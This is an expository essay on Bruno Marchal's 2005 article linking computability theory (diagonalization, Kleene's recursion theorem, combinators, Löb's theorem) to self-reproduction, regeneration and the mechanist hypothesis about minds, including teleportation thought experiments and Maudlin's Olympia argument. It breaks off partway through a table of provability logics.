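# Bruno Marchal's 2005 article "Theoretical computer science and the natural sciences"

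## The article and the ideas it starts from

*Theoretical computer science and the natural sciences* is an article by the Belgian logician Bruno Marchal, published in December 2005 in the peer-reviewed journal *Physics of Life Reviews* (volume 2, issue 4, pages 251 to 289). Marchal worked at IRIDIA, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles. He presents some basic theorems about computation, applies them to living things and to physics, and argues that a hypothesis about the mind, roughly that we are digital machines, can be tested mathematically and experimentally.

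Marchal writes for readers with very little mathematics, assuming the natural numbers, functions from natural numbers to natural numbers, some notation and, at some point, a minimal amount of linear algebra and logic. According to the abstract, he begins with Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain all such functions, explains why he finds the proof "not entirely convincing", and narrows the notion of function to those that a definite procedure can compute. This leads him to functions that have no value for some inputs, and from there to incompleteness, the limits on what any theory can prove about machines. He then modifies Cantor's method to get a theory of self-reference, which he illustrates with the division of the amoeba and the regeneration of the flatworm *Planaria*. He uses combinators, a minimal programming language, to make these ideas concrete and to sketch what observing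 nature has taught. In the last section, he returns to self-reference and its modal logics and makes his case for testability.

This account is based on the article's abstract and on related writings by Marchal: a 2004 conference paper, a memoir, and posts to an internet mailing list. The details of the proofs come from these related writings.

The article's theorems about programs hold whatever one thinks about minds, but the new relations that Marchal proposes between computer science, biology and physics depend on what he calls "philosophical, if not theological, hypotheses". For a seminar of the same title on 21 October 2005, Marchal (2005) wrote that if we assume a digital version of Descartes' idea that we are machines, then the physical sciences must be derivable from pure computer science, without assuming any physical things to begin with. A reader who rejects that assumption can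 still accept the mathematics and the self-reproducing programs, but has no reason to accept the conclusion about physics.

### The mechanist hypothesis

Marchal calls this condition "comp" or computationalism; here it is called the "mechanist hypothesis". In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), he builds it from three assumptions.

The first assumption, about survival, is that there is some level of detail at which a doctor could replace a person's parts with a working digital copy without the person noticing any change. Marchal calls this the substitution level. He assumes only that it exists, and argues that nobody could know for certain which level it is. Marchal (2023), in *The Amoeba's Secret*, the English version of his memoir, uses books as an example. Replacing chapter four of *In Search of Lost Time* with chapter four of *Alice in Wonderland* would spoil Proust's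 novel, but replacing the novel letter by letter, with the letters kept in order, would preserve its content. The level may be very fine, and Marchal allows the parts to include things outside the skull, even the entire universe, provided that a computer could simulate it perfectly.

The second assumption is Church's thesis, named after the American logician Alonzo Church. It is the claim that every function computable by a definite procedure can be computed in any universal programming language. The third is arithmetical realism, the view that statements such as "1+1=2" or "a certain program will eventually stop" are true or false independently of us and of any physical universe. Marchal distinguishes this from the much stronger view that only numbers exist.

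Survival is by far the most disputable of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that Church's thesis concerns what a human being could in principle work out by rote with paper and pencil. Someone can accept that thesis without hesitation and still refuse the operation. Marchal takes the hypothesis as a starting point, without defending it, and looks for its consequences. He accepts that a contradiction among them would refute it, but not that mere strangeness would. In the memoir he remarks that this approach is oddly original, since the large literature on mechanism consists of arguments for or against it.

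The article's opening mathematics depends on Church's thesis and, at one point, a little arithmetical realism, but not on any assumption about survival.

### Cantor's diagonal

Suppose f1, f2, f3, … is a complete list of the functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. A table of their values has a row for each function and a column for each input, starting from 1. The first five rows might look like this.

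| Function | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1(n) = 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f2(n) = n | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| f3(n) = n² | 1 | 4 | **9** | 16 | 25 |
| f4(n) = 2ⁿ | 2 | 4 | 8 | **16** | 32 |
| f5(n) = n! | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | **120** |
| g(n) = fn(n) + 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 17 | 121 |

The function g takes the bold number in each column and adds 1, so it differs from f1 at input 1, from f2 at input 2, and so on. If g were in row k of the list, g(k) would equal both fk(k) and fk(k) + 1. Subtracting fk(k) from both gives 0 = 1, which is impossible, so g is not on the list. The argument does not depend on which functions are in the rows, so every such list is incomplete. This method of building an object that differs from every item on a list is called diagonalization.

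The proof is standard, and the Open Logic Project (2026) sets it as an exercise in its open textbook. Marchal probably accepted the theorem itself, since Marchal (2007), in *Key Post 1, toward Church Thesis and Lobian machine*, grants that ordinary set theory proves it. In that post, he is uneasy about the functions involved. A function in Cantor's sense can be an endless sequence of values with no rule behind it, and he says that treating such a sequence as a finished thing means calling on "Gods" who can see all of it. Marchal (2009), in *Re: The seven step series*, adds that there seem to be too many of these functions. The functions people meet in mathematics and physics, such as 2ⁿ and the factorial, come with a recipe. He therefore keeps only functions with a recipe and looks at what happens to the proof.

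### Functions with a recipe

A recipe here means what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as a finite set of exact instructions that gives its result after finitely many steps and can be followed without insight.

Every recipe is a finite text in a finite alphabet. All such texts can be listed by length, with texts of the same length in alphabetical order. Removing the texts that are not recipes for functions leaves a list of recipes for all computable functions. Since no list contains all functions, most functions have no recipe.

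The new list of computable functions exists, but no program can print it. In the abstract, Marchal calls this the "non algorithmic enumerability of the computable functions". Cantor's argument seems to show that the list cannot exist. Each fn on it is computable and adding 1 is computable, so g looks computable and ought to be on the list, but it cannot be. Marchal put this puzzle to his correspondents in September 2009 and answered it the next day. He explained that Cantor's argument fails here because computing g(777) requires first finding the 777th function, and no procedure does that (Marchal 2009).

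The 2004 paper contains a sharper version. Marchal imagines a programming language, T-Fortran, whose grammar admits only programs that stop with an answer on every input. Functions that have a value for every input are total functions. Suppose that T-Fortran could express all the total computable functions. A program could print the T-Fortran programs in order, P1, P2, P3, …, and this time

g(n) = Pn(n) + 1

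really is computable: find the nth program, run it on n, wait for the answer, which is sure to come, and add 1. The function g is also total. So some program Pk in the language must compute it, and then Pk(k) = Pk(k) + 1, which no number satisfies. However cleverly one designs the grammar, the language leaves out a total computable function. Languages of this kind do exist. If every loop in a program must have a fixed number of repetitions before it starts, every program stops, and some computable functions have no program.

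Marchal (2009), writing as if he were criticizing himself, considers adding the missing function g to the language. The same construction then yields a second missing function, and adding that one yields a third. A new instruction can supply the whole series at once, but the construction then yields yet another missing function. No constructive way of continuing this process reaches a complete language. At this stage, Marchal seems to have proved that no universal language is possible, and hence that Church's thesis is false.

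### Programs that never stop

Stephen Kleene thought so too at first. When Church proposed to define computability by his own formal language, the lambda calculus, Kleene tried to refute him with this diagonal argument. His failure convinced him that Church was right. He later gave Church's thesis its name, in 1952 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Church's language escapes the diagonal argument because some of its programs never stop. Some Fortran programs never stop either. Fortran programs compute partial functions, which may have no value for some inputs because the program runs forever on them. Total functions, which have a value for every input, are a special case. A program can print all Fortran programs in order, F1, F2, F3, …, because it only needs to check their grammar. The diagonal function g(n) = Fn(n) + 1 therefore has a Fortran program, which appears on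 the list as some Fk.

When Fk runs on its own number k, it looks up program number k, which is Fk itself, and starts that program on k. The second run does the same, and so on without end, so no run ever gets as far as adding 1. Fk(k) therefore has no value, and the contradiction disappears because there is no number to subtract from both sides of Fk(k) = Fk(k) + 1. In Marchal's phrase, the computer crashes. In his 2007 post, he concludes that a machine can be universal or "secure", in the sense of always returning an answer, but not both.

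A universal machine can imitate any other digital machine when given that machine's description. In Marchal's notation, a program number u is universal if, given the pair of numbers x and y, it gives the same result as program x on input y. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936. It is a theorem that one Turing machine can imitate all the others, but the further claim that it can compute everything computable requires Church's thesis.

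Kleene's failure to refute Church's thesis closes off just one way of finding a counterexample, and in 2007 Marchal concludes from it only that the thesis remains consistent. The agreement between different definitions of computability seems to be stronger evidence. Church's lambda calculus, the recursive functions and Turing's machines looked very different, but Church, Kleene and Turing proved that they yield exactly the same functions of positive integers. Even so, the logician Emil Post objected in 1936 to presenting the thesis as a definition, because that would hide the need to keep checking it. Kurt Gödel at first rejected Church's proposal but accepted it after reading Turing. In 1946 he called it "a kind of miracle" that diagonalization does not lead outside the computable functions, although it does lead outside every formal notion of proof.

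Marchal states the thesis for both total and partial functions. Kleene stated it for total functions, and only some later authors extend it to partial ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Recursive Functions*. The incompleteness argument that follows also works with Kleene's narrower version.

### From Church's thesis to incompleteness

The list F1, F2, F3, … includes programs for all the total computable functions, but no Fortran program can correctly decide, for every n, whether Fn computes a total function. Suppose a program D could. A second program could then go down the list, apply D to each entry and print the ones that pass. It would print a list of programs for all the total computable functions, which the T-Fortran argument has already ruled out. Church's thesis extends this result from Fortran programs to every definite method, in any present or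 future language.

A similar limit applies to any theory that is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, and whose proofs a program can check. If the theory could settle for every n whether Fn is total, a program could search through all texts in order of length until it found a proof one way or the other. This program would be D, which cannot exist, so some truths about which programs are total have no proof in the theory.

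The diagonal argument gives an example of a program that always stops, although the theory can't prove that it does. A program can list all the programs that the theory proves total, and there are infinitely many of these if the theory includes a little arithmetic. Let h(n) be the value of the nth listed program at n, plus 1. Because the theory is sound, every listed program stops on every input, so h is total. But h differs from the nth listed function at n, so no program for h is on the list, which means the theory can't prove that any such program is total. Adding the missing statement as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but the same argument then produces another true statement that the new theory can't prove.

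This reasoning assumes that each program either is total or is not, whether or not anybody can find out, and Marchal identifies this assumption as where arithmetical realism comes in. Someone who held that a mathematical statement is true only once we have a proof would not accept that there are truths without proofs, but the result that D does not exist would still hold.

None of this mathematics is new, and Marchal credits the derivation to Post, who found it in the early 1920s, about ten years before Gödel published his incompleteness theorem in 1931. *A user-friendly Introduction to (un)Computability and Unprovability via "Church's Thesis"*, a teaching text from York University in Toronto, derives unprovability from Church's thesis in the same way.

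The implications of incompleteness for the mechanist hypothesis are more contentious. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used Gödel's theorem to argue that we are not machines. In the 2004 paper Marchal sides with Judson Webb, who drew nearly the opposite lesson. If some theory settled every question about which programs are total, the forbidden list would exist, its diagonal function would be computable but missing from every language, and Church's thesis would be false. Gödel proved incompleteness without relying on the thesis, so the thesis has passed a test it might have failed, which Webb counts as a confirmation. His point is fair for Church's thesis, but that is only one of the three assumptions, and the point gives no reason to think that anyone would survive the doctor's operation. According to Marchal, logicians do generally accept a weaker claim than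 the one Lucas and Penrose wanted, namely that if we are consistent machines, we cannot know which machines we are.

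## Self-reproduction, regeneration and the combinators

Marchal uses diagonalization to show what lists, programs and theories cannot do. He also uses it to build things, starting with a program that produces a copy of itself.

A chapter of the memoir opens with a riddle: if DA gives AA, DB gives BB and DC gives CC, what does DD give? D doubles whatever comes after it, so DD gives DD. Marchal concludes that any environment rich enough to support things that copy others can also support things that copy themselves.

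The same trick works in English:

> Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with the whole instruction again. The same words are used in two ways, since the reader obeys those outside the quotation marks and copies those inside them. This avoids the infinite regress that would arise if the instruction had to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of that description, and so on. Programmers have written self-copying programs on this principle in LISP, Fortran, ALGOL 60 and many other languages.

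### Kleene's recursion theorem

A program can do more with its own text than print it. Suppose D applied to A gives T(AA), where T is any transformation a program can carry out. Then DD gives T(DD). If T counts letters, for example, DD gives the number of letters in its own text.

This is the idea behind the recursion theorem, which Kleene published in 1938. Take any program G with two inputs. The theorem provides a program E that, on every input y, gives the same result as G does on E's own text and y. To construct E, write ⟨xx⟩ for the text of program x with its own text already filled in as its first input. Filling in an input is a mechanical edit, so there is a program D that takes x and y, writes out ⟨xx⟩ and runs G on the result:

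D(x, y) = G(⟨xx⟩, y)

Now let E be ⟨DD⟩. Running E on y means running D on its own text and y, so

E(y) = D(D, y) = G(⟨DD⟩, y) = G(E, y).

If G prints its first input, E prints itself. More generally, a programmer can write instructions that refer to the program's own text, and the theorem guarantees that some program carries them out.

In the memoir, Marchal uses this to prove Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a program called STOP? could. Then another program could apply STOP? to its own text, run forever if the answer was "it stops", and stop if the answer was "it runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so STOP? cannot exist. Gödel's construction of sentences that refer to themselves follows the same pattern.

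### The amoeba and the flatworm

Marchal's interest in self-copying began with amoebas, on which he gave a school talk at the age of eight. He wanted to know whether an amoeba survives its own division. He later learned from molecular genetics how a cell copies itself, but the explanation depended on chemistry, which seemed to depend on continuous mathematics. He wondered whether the amoeba divided itself or the universe divided the amoeba. In the early 1970s he found *Gödel's Proof*, a short book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman, in a London bookshop. The book made him think there could be an "abstract amoeba" that reproduced by manipulating symbols, without chemistry.

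In this model the program is the organism, and the computer that runs it is the environment. Division occurs if T(X) is defined as two copies of X. The program DD then prints two copies of itself, and if the computer keeps running the copies, there are four, then eight. The two copies are identical, so each has an equal claim to be the original. Marchal was struck that neither could convince the other that it was the survivor.

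When a flatworm called a planarian is sliced up, each piece can grow into a complete miniature worm in a week or two, according to *Planaria*, a page by the Exploratorium science museum in San Francisco. Marchal studied these worms between 1982 and 1985, and they inspired his approach to regeneration and to how cells become different from one another. His paper "Amoeba, Planaria, and Dreaming Machines" appeared in 1992.

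The recursion theorem yields a simple program of this kind, although Marchal's own construction may differ. Suppose a worm has a head cell, a middle cell and a tail cell. Each runs the same program P, with its position, 1, 2 or 3, filled in. Normally a cell does the job for its position, but if it receives the signal "cut", it prints three copies of P, one for each position. P can do this because the recursion theorem lets it use its own text. Any cell can therefore rebuild the whole worm. The cells differ only in their position number, much as an animal's cells carry nearly the same DNA but use different parts of it.

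P shows only that a part can contain enough information to rebuild the whole, and the model leaves out most of what a real worm does. It assumes that each cell is given its position and a signal when the worm has been cut. A real tail keeps its tissue and grows the missing head, rather than printing a new worm beside itself. While it does so, some of its cells destroy themselves to supply energy, and it shrinks until it is in proportion to the new head. Later modellers have worked on these problems directly. *A Comprehensive Conceptual and Computational Dynamics Framework for Autonomous Regeneration Systems* describes a simulated flatworm-like organism, with many cells in each of its head, body and tail, that can recover its shape from any damage. The paper also raises the possibility that groups of cells store a representation of the shape they should rebuild.

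### Do these programs explain anything about cells?

The strongest point in the model's favour is that it uses a description in two ways, as a cell does. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins, and when it divides, it copies the DNA letter by letter, whatever the letters mean. The mathematician John von Neumann used descriptions in both ways in his designs for self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

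Saying that DNA is a program is a much larger step, which Longo and Tendero reject in *DNA, Differential Methods and the Böhm-Out Technique*. A program gives the same result every time on any compatible computer, and engineers work hard to keep it that way. But a genome acts inside a cell, where almost everything affects almost everything else. Moving certain genes that control body layout can cause malformations in an embryo, but changing the pressure at the right moment can cause similar ones. Removing a stretch of DNA sometimes has no visible effect, while changing a single letter may have a large one.

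They also question what geneticists can infer from such experiments, in which a geneticist changes a gene and observes which trait changes. Computer scientists work out what a program computes by starting from a theory of what programs mean, not by changing an instruction here and there. Small differences between programs become informative only within that theory. Biology, they argue, has no comparable theory leading from genes to traits. They compare genetic programs to a hollow that rain wears in a boulder, which causes turbulence that wears a second hollow further down. Calling the first hollow a program for making the second would explain nothing about either.

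Some of this criticism applies to Marchal. In the memoir he says he first encountered the "if… then… else" of computer science in François Jacob and Jacques Monod's work on the lactose operon, a group of bacterial genes involved in digesting milk sugar. Longo and Tendero trace the idea of a genetic program to the same work. Self-copying is also much easier for a program than for a cell. The program reproduces only its text, on a computer somebody else built, whereas a dividing amoeba has to supply both daughters with the machinery that reads DNA.

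The criticism does not affect the recursion theorem, because the theorem is not about DNA. It resolves a real puzzle by showing that something can contain instructions for making itself without an infinite regress, but it does not show how any cell does this. The mechanist hypothesis does not require DNA to be a program either. Because living things are sensitive to small disturbances, the substitution level may be very fine, but a copy could develop differently from the original in many ways without the person noticing a change.

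The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen raised a related objection based on self-reference. He thought that living things model themselves, found that this led to paradoxes and infinite regresses in ordinary mathematics, and concluded that "life is not an algorithm". In *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue that time removes the paradoxes by turning a self-referential loop into a process, but that systems that change their own rules are still hard to describe with conventional formalisms.

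Kleene's theorem partly answers this, because it shows that ordinary programs can refer to their entire text without paradox, provided we accept that some of them never stop. Rosen's conclusion therefore needs more support than self-reference alone. But in DD the programmer chooses T in advance. T can make each copy different from its parent, and can even change the copying rule, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the endless novelty of evolution. Abramsky and colleagues would like models in which the rules for changing rules can themselves change. They look for these partly in genetic programming and self-modifying algorithms, which are still forms of computation.

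Marchal writes in the memoir that Gödel's theorem applies to bacteria and amoebas. As a student he had wanted to find out whether the genetic circuits of the bacterium *E. coli* could compute everything computable, but he never carried out the project. Akhlaghpour wrote in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation* (2020) that no naturally existing biological system was yet known to be capable of universal computation. A cell does not need that ability to divide, since copying requires much less, but without it there is little reason to apply theorems about universal machines to the cell.

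### Two symbols and two rules

The programs above leave a lot to the computer that runs them. Marchal uses combinators to bring more of the process into view. Moses Schönfinkel presented them in 1920, and Haskell Curry rediscovered them about ten years later. An expression is K, S or two expressions put together, the first applied to the second. There are only two rules:

KXY = X

SXYZ = XZ(YZ)

X, Y and Z stand for any expressions. Expressions group from the left unless parentheses show otherwise, so KXY means (KX)Y. K takes two arguments and discards the second. S takes three and uses the third twice. Computation ends when no part of the expression matches either rule. For example, KKK becomes K, while K(KK) stays as it is because K has only one argument.

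These rules are enough to make an expression that leaves its argument unchanged:

SKKX = KX(KX) = X

The first step uses the rule for S, and the second uses the rule for K to throw away the second KX. We can therefore write I for SKK. The other useful combinators can also be built from K and S.

| Combinator | Rule | Effect | Made from |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | IX = X | Leaves X unchanged | SKK |
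| M | MX = XX | Copies X | SII |
| B | BXYZ = X(YZ) | Regroups | S(KS)K |
| C | CXYZ = XZY | Swaps Y and Z | S(BBS)(KK) |
| W | WXY = XYY | Copies Y | SS(KI) |

K and S can compute every partial computable function, with suitable expressions standing for numbers. They form a universal language, so some expressions must run forever.

M is the D of Marchal's riddle. Applying it to itself gives

SII(SII) = I(SII)(I(SII)) = SII(SII).

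Here the expression itself is running, whereas the English instruction produced a text and finished. In a 2018 mailing-list post, Marchal compared MM to the BASIC program "10 goto 10", which jumps back to its own line forever. The comparison is fair, and it means MM is a poor model of how an amoeba reproduces, since there is never more than one copy of MM.

A more general construction works for any expression T. Let D be BTM. Then DX = T(MX) = T(XX), so DD = T(DD). If we choose M for T and call the resulting expression E, then E = ME = EE. E has become two copies of itself, and each can divide again. T can only apply, copy or discard DD. Unlike a program in Kleene's theorem, it cannot inspect the text of DD, for example to count its letters.

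### Erasing, copying and the laws of physics

Marchal (2005) does not specify in the abstract which lessons from observing nature he describes with the combinators, but his mailing-list thread on them suggests two. There he uses the logician Raymond Smullyan's bird names, calling K the kestrel and S the starling.

The first lesson is that the combinator K, called the Kestrel, erases information. KXY reduces to X, and we cannot recover Y from X. Newton's laws do not lose information in this way, because the complete state of a system at one time fixes both its past and its future. Marchal wrote that Newton's lesson is, roughly, that "there are no Kestrels". He also asked whether a physical direction of time might need them.

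The second lesson concerns copying. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a device could copy two distinguishable states a and b, turning a into aa and b into bb. Quantum laws are linear, so the device must turn the combined state a + b into aa + bb. But two copies of a + b would be

(a + b)(a + b) = aa + ab + ba + bb,

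which is a different state. (I have left out the numerical factors, which do not affect the argument.) Marchal suggested that this no-cloning theorem gives us reason to doubt the starling too, since S copies its third argument.

This is too strong if taken literally. It would rule out the amoeba, because M and E both depend on copying. The theorem rules out a device that copies every combination of a and b, and therefore a starling that works on every quantum state, but it allows a device that copies a and b themselves. The letters of DNA and the bits in a computer are distinguishable alternatives like a and b, so cells and computers can copy them freely.

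If we remove K, S and every other combinator that erases or copies, we are left with B, C and I, which use each argument exactly once. The comparison with physics has a serious basis in the computer scientist Samson Abramsky's work on reversible computation, within which *λ-calculus and Reversible Automatic Combinators* (2018) studies combinators of this kind. But B, C and I are too weak to be a universal language. Each use of their rules removes one symbol and adds none, so an expression with 100 symbols stops after at most 99 steps. A language whose programs all stop cannot be universal, by Marchal's 2004 argument about T-Fortran.

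Reversible computers can be universal. They apply the same rules repeatedly, whereas B, C and I disappear as they are used. Lemonnier (2025), in *A Recipe for the Semantics of Reversible Programming*, sums up the aim of one reversible language as "Reversibility, but not totality", meaning that its programs can be undone but need not always stop. B, C and I are not fully reversible as rewriting rules, because II and III both end up as I, and we cannot tell from the final I which we started with.

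Keeping a record can also make erasing and copying reversible. In *Reversible Combinatory Logic*, Di Pierro, Hankin and Wiklicky (2006) attach a history to every expression. When K discards Y, the history stores Y and the place where the step happened, and it also records when W copies something. Each step can then be undone in exactly one way, and the system can still carry out every computation of ordinary combinatory logic, although very inefficiently. The history grows as the computation goes forward, which they interpret as the passage of time. This suggests, in answer to Marchal's question about kestrels, that a process can have a direction even though nothing in the whole system is lost.

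Quantum computing also has its own combinator languages. *Quantum Information Effects* (2021) starts with a language for reversible computation and adds operations for quantum states. The result can approximate any reversible quantum computation. Starting with reversible operations seems to model the physics better than deleting K and S from a language designed for something else.

Marchal accepted much of this in a post of October 2018. He pointed out that K alone can be removed, because a machine can keep information instead of erasing it, and B, C, W and I still form a universal language. He agreed that removing copying as well destroys universality, but said that additional operations can restore it. He also wrote that starting from B, C and I would be "a bit like cheating", because on the mechanist hypothesis whatever we can observe must be derived from self-reference. In the original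 thread he had said he expected such a derivation to show that kestrels and starlings may exist, but that a machine reasoning correctly about itself should be able to prove that it cannot observe them.

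## How the hypothesis about minds is made testable

The 2005 article's abstract does not include the argument for testability, so this reconstruction follows Marchal's 2004 paper. He first argues that if the mechanist hypothesis is true, the laws of physics must follow from facts about computation. He then uses provability logic to work out some features of those laws, so that physicists could compare them with the real ones.

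### Eight thought experiments

A scanner in Brussels records a traveller down to the substitution level and destroys the original. A machine in Helsinki rebuilds the traveller from the record. The mechanist hypothesis implies that the traveller survives, since this is only the doctor's operation carried out at a distance.

In the second experiment, the machine waits a year before using the record. An observer notices the delay, but the traveller cannot. Marchal defines the first-person view as the contents of a diary the traveller carries through the machine, and the third-person view as what an outside observer would write.

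In the third, the record goes to both Washington and Moscow. The observer can predict the whole outcome, with one traveller stepping out in each city. But neither diary will contain the words "I am in both cities", and the traveller in Brussels cannot work out which city will appear in the next entry. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. Because the two cities play the same role, he gives each a probability of 1/2.

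A delay in rebuilding the traveller in one of the cities doesn't change the chance of waking up there, because neither diary could record the delay. In the fifth experiment, the scanner leaves the original alive in Brussels and sends a copy to Amsterdam. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as being rebuilt there with no delay, so the chance of waking up in each city is still 1/2, which he admits is counterintuitive. This case also shows why nobody can prove the hypothesis by travelling. A sceptic who is certain of waking up in Brussels will find out in Amsterdam that this was wrong, but will never convince the sceptic who stayed behind.

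The sixth experiment replaces the real cities with simulated ones. If the simulation is good enough, the traveller can't tell the difference for some time, so the odds again stay the same.

The seventh introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs all programs. Because some programs never stop, it alternates between them, running the first step of the first program, then the first step of the second, the second step of the first, and so on. If people have digital copies, the dovetailer reaches every state of every copy infinitely often, since there are infinitely many ways to program the same computation.

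Suppose a computer somewhere in the universe runs the dovetailer forever, and you are about to drop a pen. The program also produces your present state, followed by many different continuations. Delays and simulations make no difference to what you should expect, so your expectations must take all these continuations into account. Marchal concludes that physics, understood as the science of what we can expect to observe, reduces to a measure on these continuations, which is a way of weighting them.

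Someone could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the universe is too small to run much of the dovetailer. The eighth experiment is meant to answer this objection by showing that experience does not depend on physical activity. Statements about what the dovetailer does at each step are true in arithmetic, whether or not anyone builds a computer to run it, and Marchal argues that their truth is enough for experience to occur.

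### Whether duplication gives a probability

One might object that the traveller in Brussels is not ignorant of anything. In *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Standish (2016) calls the question of which future self is the real one "ill-posed", but accepts that nobody could predict the experience.

Marchal justifies the odds of 1/2 by betting and by repetition. If the traveller and all the copies go through the duplication ten times, there are 1,024 diaries, and 672 of them name Washington four, five or six times. But counting every diary equally already assumes the odds it is meant to justify. His better reply is that he uses 1/2 only to simplify. The argument needs some measure of uncertainty, whatever its values, that delays and simulations do not affect.

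That measure is hard to specify. Marchal (2000) raised the problem in a mailing-list post, *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*. Suppose the traveller wakes up in ten simulations, one of Washington and nine identical ones of Moscow. The probability of Moscow is 9/10 if we count copies, but 1/2 if we count only experiences that the traveller could tell apart. The second rule fits better with ignoring undetectable differences, but when applied to the dovetailer it gives equal weight to every pattern of signals that could reach the brain next. Nearly all of these patterns are noise, so we should expect to see white noise all the time.

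We don't, so either the rule or the hypothesis is wrong. Marchal rejected the rule and tried giving weights to whole histories. He then found that histories could merge when people forgot things, and gave up on finding the weights by intuition. He thought this weakness was not fatal to the argument. I think it is more damaging than he thought, because without the weights the hypothesis makes no predictions about falling pens. Standish proposes weights that halve with each extra bit of program length, but Marchal had already argued that a similar proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber works only if one's brain is the entire multiverse.

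### Whether experience needs physical activity

For the eighth experiment, Marchal relies on an argument that he published in 1988 and that the philosopher Tim Maudlin found independently. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) gives the more detailed version. He starts with Klara, a machine running a program that, by assumption, produces a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Maudlin takes one run, puts the troughs in the order Klara visits them, and builds a second machine, Olympia. Olympia has an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying the troughs as Klara did.

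The arm alone computes nothing of interest, since it would make the same movements whatever was in the troughs. Maudlin therefore connects a stopped copy of Klara to each trough, with a float that starts the copy if the water level differs from its level in the original run. Olympia would now respond correctly to any contents of the troughs, so it is running the program. But when the original run is repeated, the levels never differ and none of the copies moves.

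It follows that at least one of these claims is false:

- Running the right program is enough to produce the toothache.
- Only a system that performs a nontrivial computation can have the toothache.
- Whether there is a toothache depends only on the physical activity going on at the time.

Maudlin rejects the first and gives up the computational theory of consciousness. Marchal keeps the mechanist hypothesis and rejects the third.

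A materialist who believes in computation could also reject the third claim and say that experience depends partly on what a system would have done. In Maudlin's best reply, every neuron in a person's brain fires in exactly the same way on two occasions, but between them somebody cuts a connection that was not used on either occasion. On the materialist's view, the person might be conscious the first time and not the second, which is hard to believe but not contradictory. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) treats the underlying problem as unresolved: computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness seems to depend only on what does happen.

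Other replies deny that Olympia is the right kind of machine. Colin Klein, in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), classes it with Turing's O-machines, which get some of their answers from an outside source, and concludes that it does not undermine arguments about ordinary Turing machines. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) counts only the causal structure a system has in itself, which excludes disconnected backup machinery. Given these replies, I think someone could reasonably accept a digital brain whose parts act on one another and still deny that Olympia has a toothache. This position is slightly weaker than Marchal's hypothesis, on which any functionally correct copy at the right level is enough, but it keeps most of what makes mechanism attractive.

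In Marchal's own version, as Standish describes it, artificial neurons in a glass plate exchange light signals while a camera films them. Someone then cuts the connections and projects the film onto the plate, so that the same neurons light up at the same times. The plate no longer contributes anything, so it can be removed, and then the lamp can be too, which leaves only a strip of film. Standish thinks the argument fails because the film is a recording of an earlier run. The experience may belong to that run, in which case replaying the film does not produce it again.

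Standish also considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which Olympia's idle copies do move in other branches. This blocks Maudlin's argument but doesn't help the materialist much. Standish thinks a multiverse would contain every possible human experience, so the seventh experiment would apply without the eighth.

Even if physical activity is unnecessary for consciousness, arithmetic may not be sufficient. In a mailing-list exchange with Marchal, Stathis Papaioannou pointed out that Maudlin's result is compatible with consciousness depending on a recording, or on any physical activity at all. Under arithmetical realism, it is true that a certain program reaches a certain state, but someone can accept that and deny that it gives anybody an experience. In *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, a later thread started by Rudnyi (2017), Marchal compared matter that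 exists independently of computation to an "invisible horse" that explains nothing. This is an appeal to simplicity, which is much weaker than showing that mechanism and materialism contradict each other.

### What a machine can prove about its own proofs

Provability logic lets Marchal avoid working out the weights before asking which observations would be certain. He replaces the traveller with a sound machine that proves theorems of arithmetic, and studies what it can prove about itself. Bp means "the machine proves p", ¬p means "not p", and f stands for a contradiction. So ¬Bf means the machine is consistent, and ¬B¬p means it cannot refute p.

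The central result is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the machine proves Bp → p, meaning "if I can prove p, then p is true". Self-reference provides a sentence k for which the machine also proves

k ↔ (Bk → p).

The machine can now prove p as follows. If k is provable, so are Bk → p and Bk, and hence p. This gives Bk → Bp. Combining this with Bp → p gives Bk → p, which is equivalent to k. The machine has therefore proved k, so it can prove Bk, and from Bk and Bk → p it gets p.

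A machine can thus prove "if I can prove p, then p is true" only when it can prove p anyway. The machine can prove this fact about itself, in the form of Löb's formula:

B(Bp → p) → Bp

If p is the contradiction f, then Bp → p means that the machine is consistent. A consistent machine therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The logic G consists of propositional logic, Löb's formula and B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq), together with the rule that if p is a theorem, so is Bp. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of G are exactly the formulas that the machine can prove whatever arithmetical sentences we substitute for the letters. The logic G* takes the theorems of G, adds Bp → p and drops the rule. Solovay proved that its theorems are exactly the formulas that are true for all substitutions. For example, ¬Bf is a theorem of G* but not of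 G.

A program can decide whether any given formula belongs to either logic. The logics are also the same for every sound machine that proves at least the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the natural numbers. This matters to Marchal because the laws of physics should not depend on which machine observes them.

### From provability to quantum logic

B describes the machine from outside, as a system that produces proofs. Marchal represents the first-person view with a definition from Plato's *Theaetetus*, knowledge as true belief, and adds two variants. The table also lists his names for the logics that result when he applies these definitions to the dovetailer's computations.

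| Formula | Marchal's reading | Resulting logic |
|---|---|---|
| Bp & p | The machine knows p | S4Grz1 |
| Bp & ¬B¬p | The machine bets on p | Z1* |
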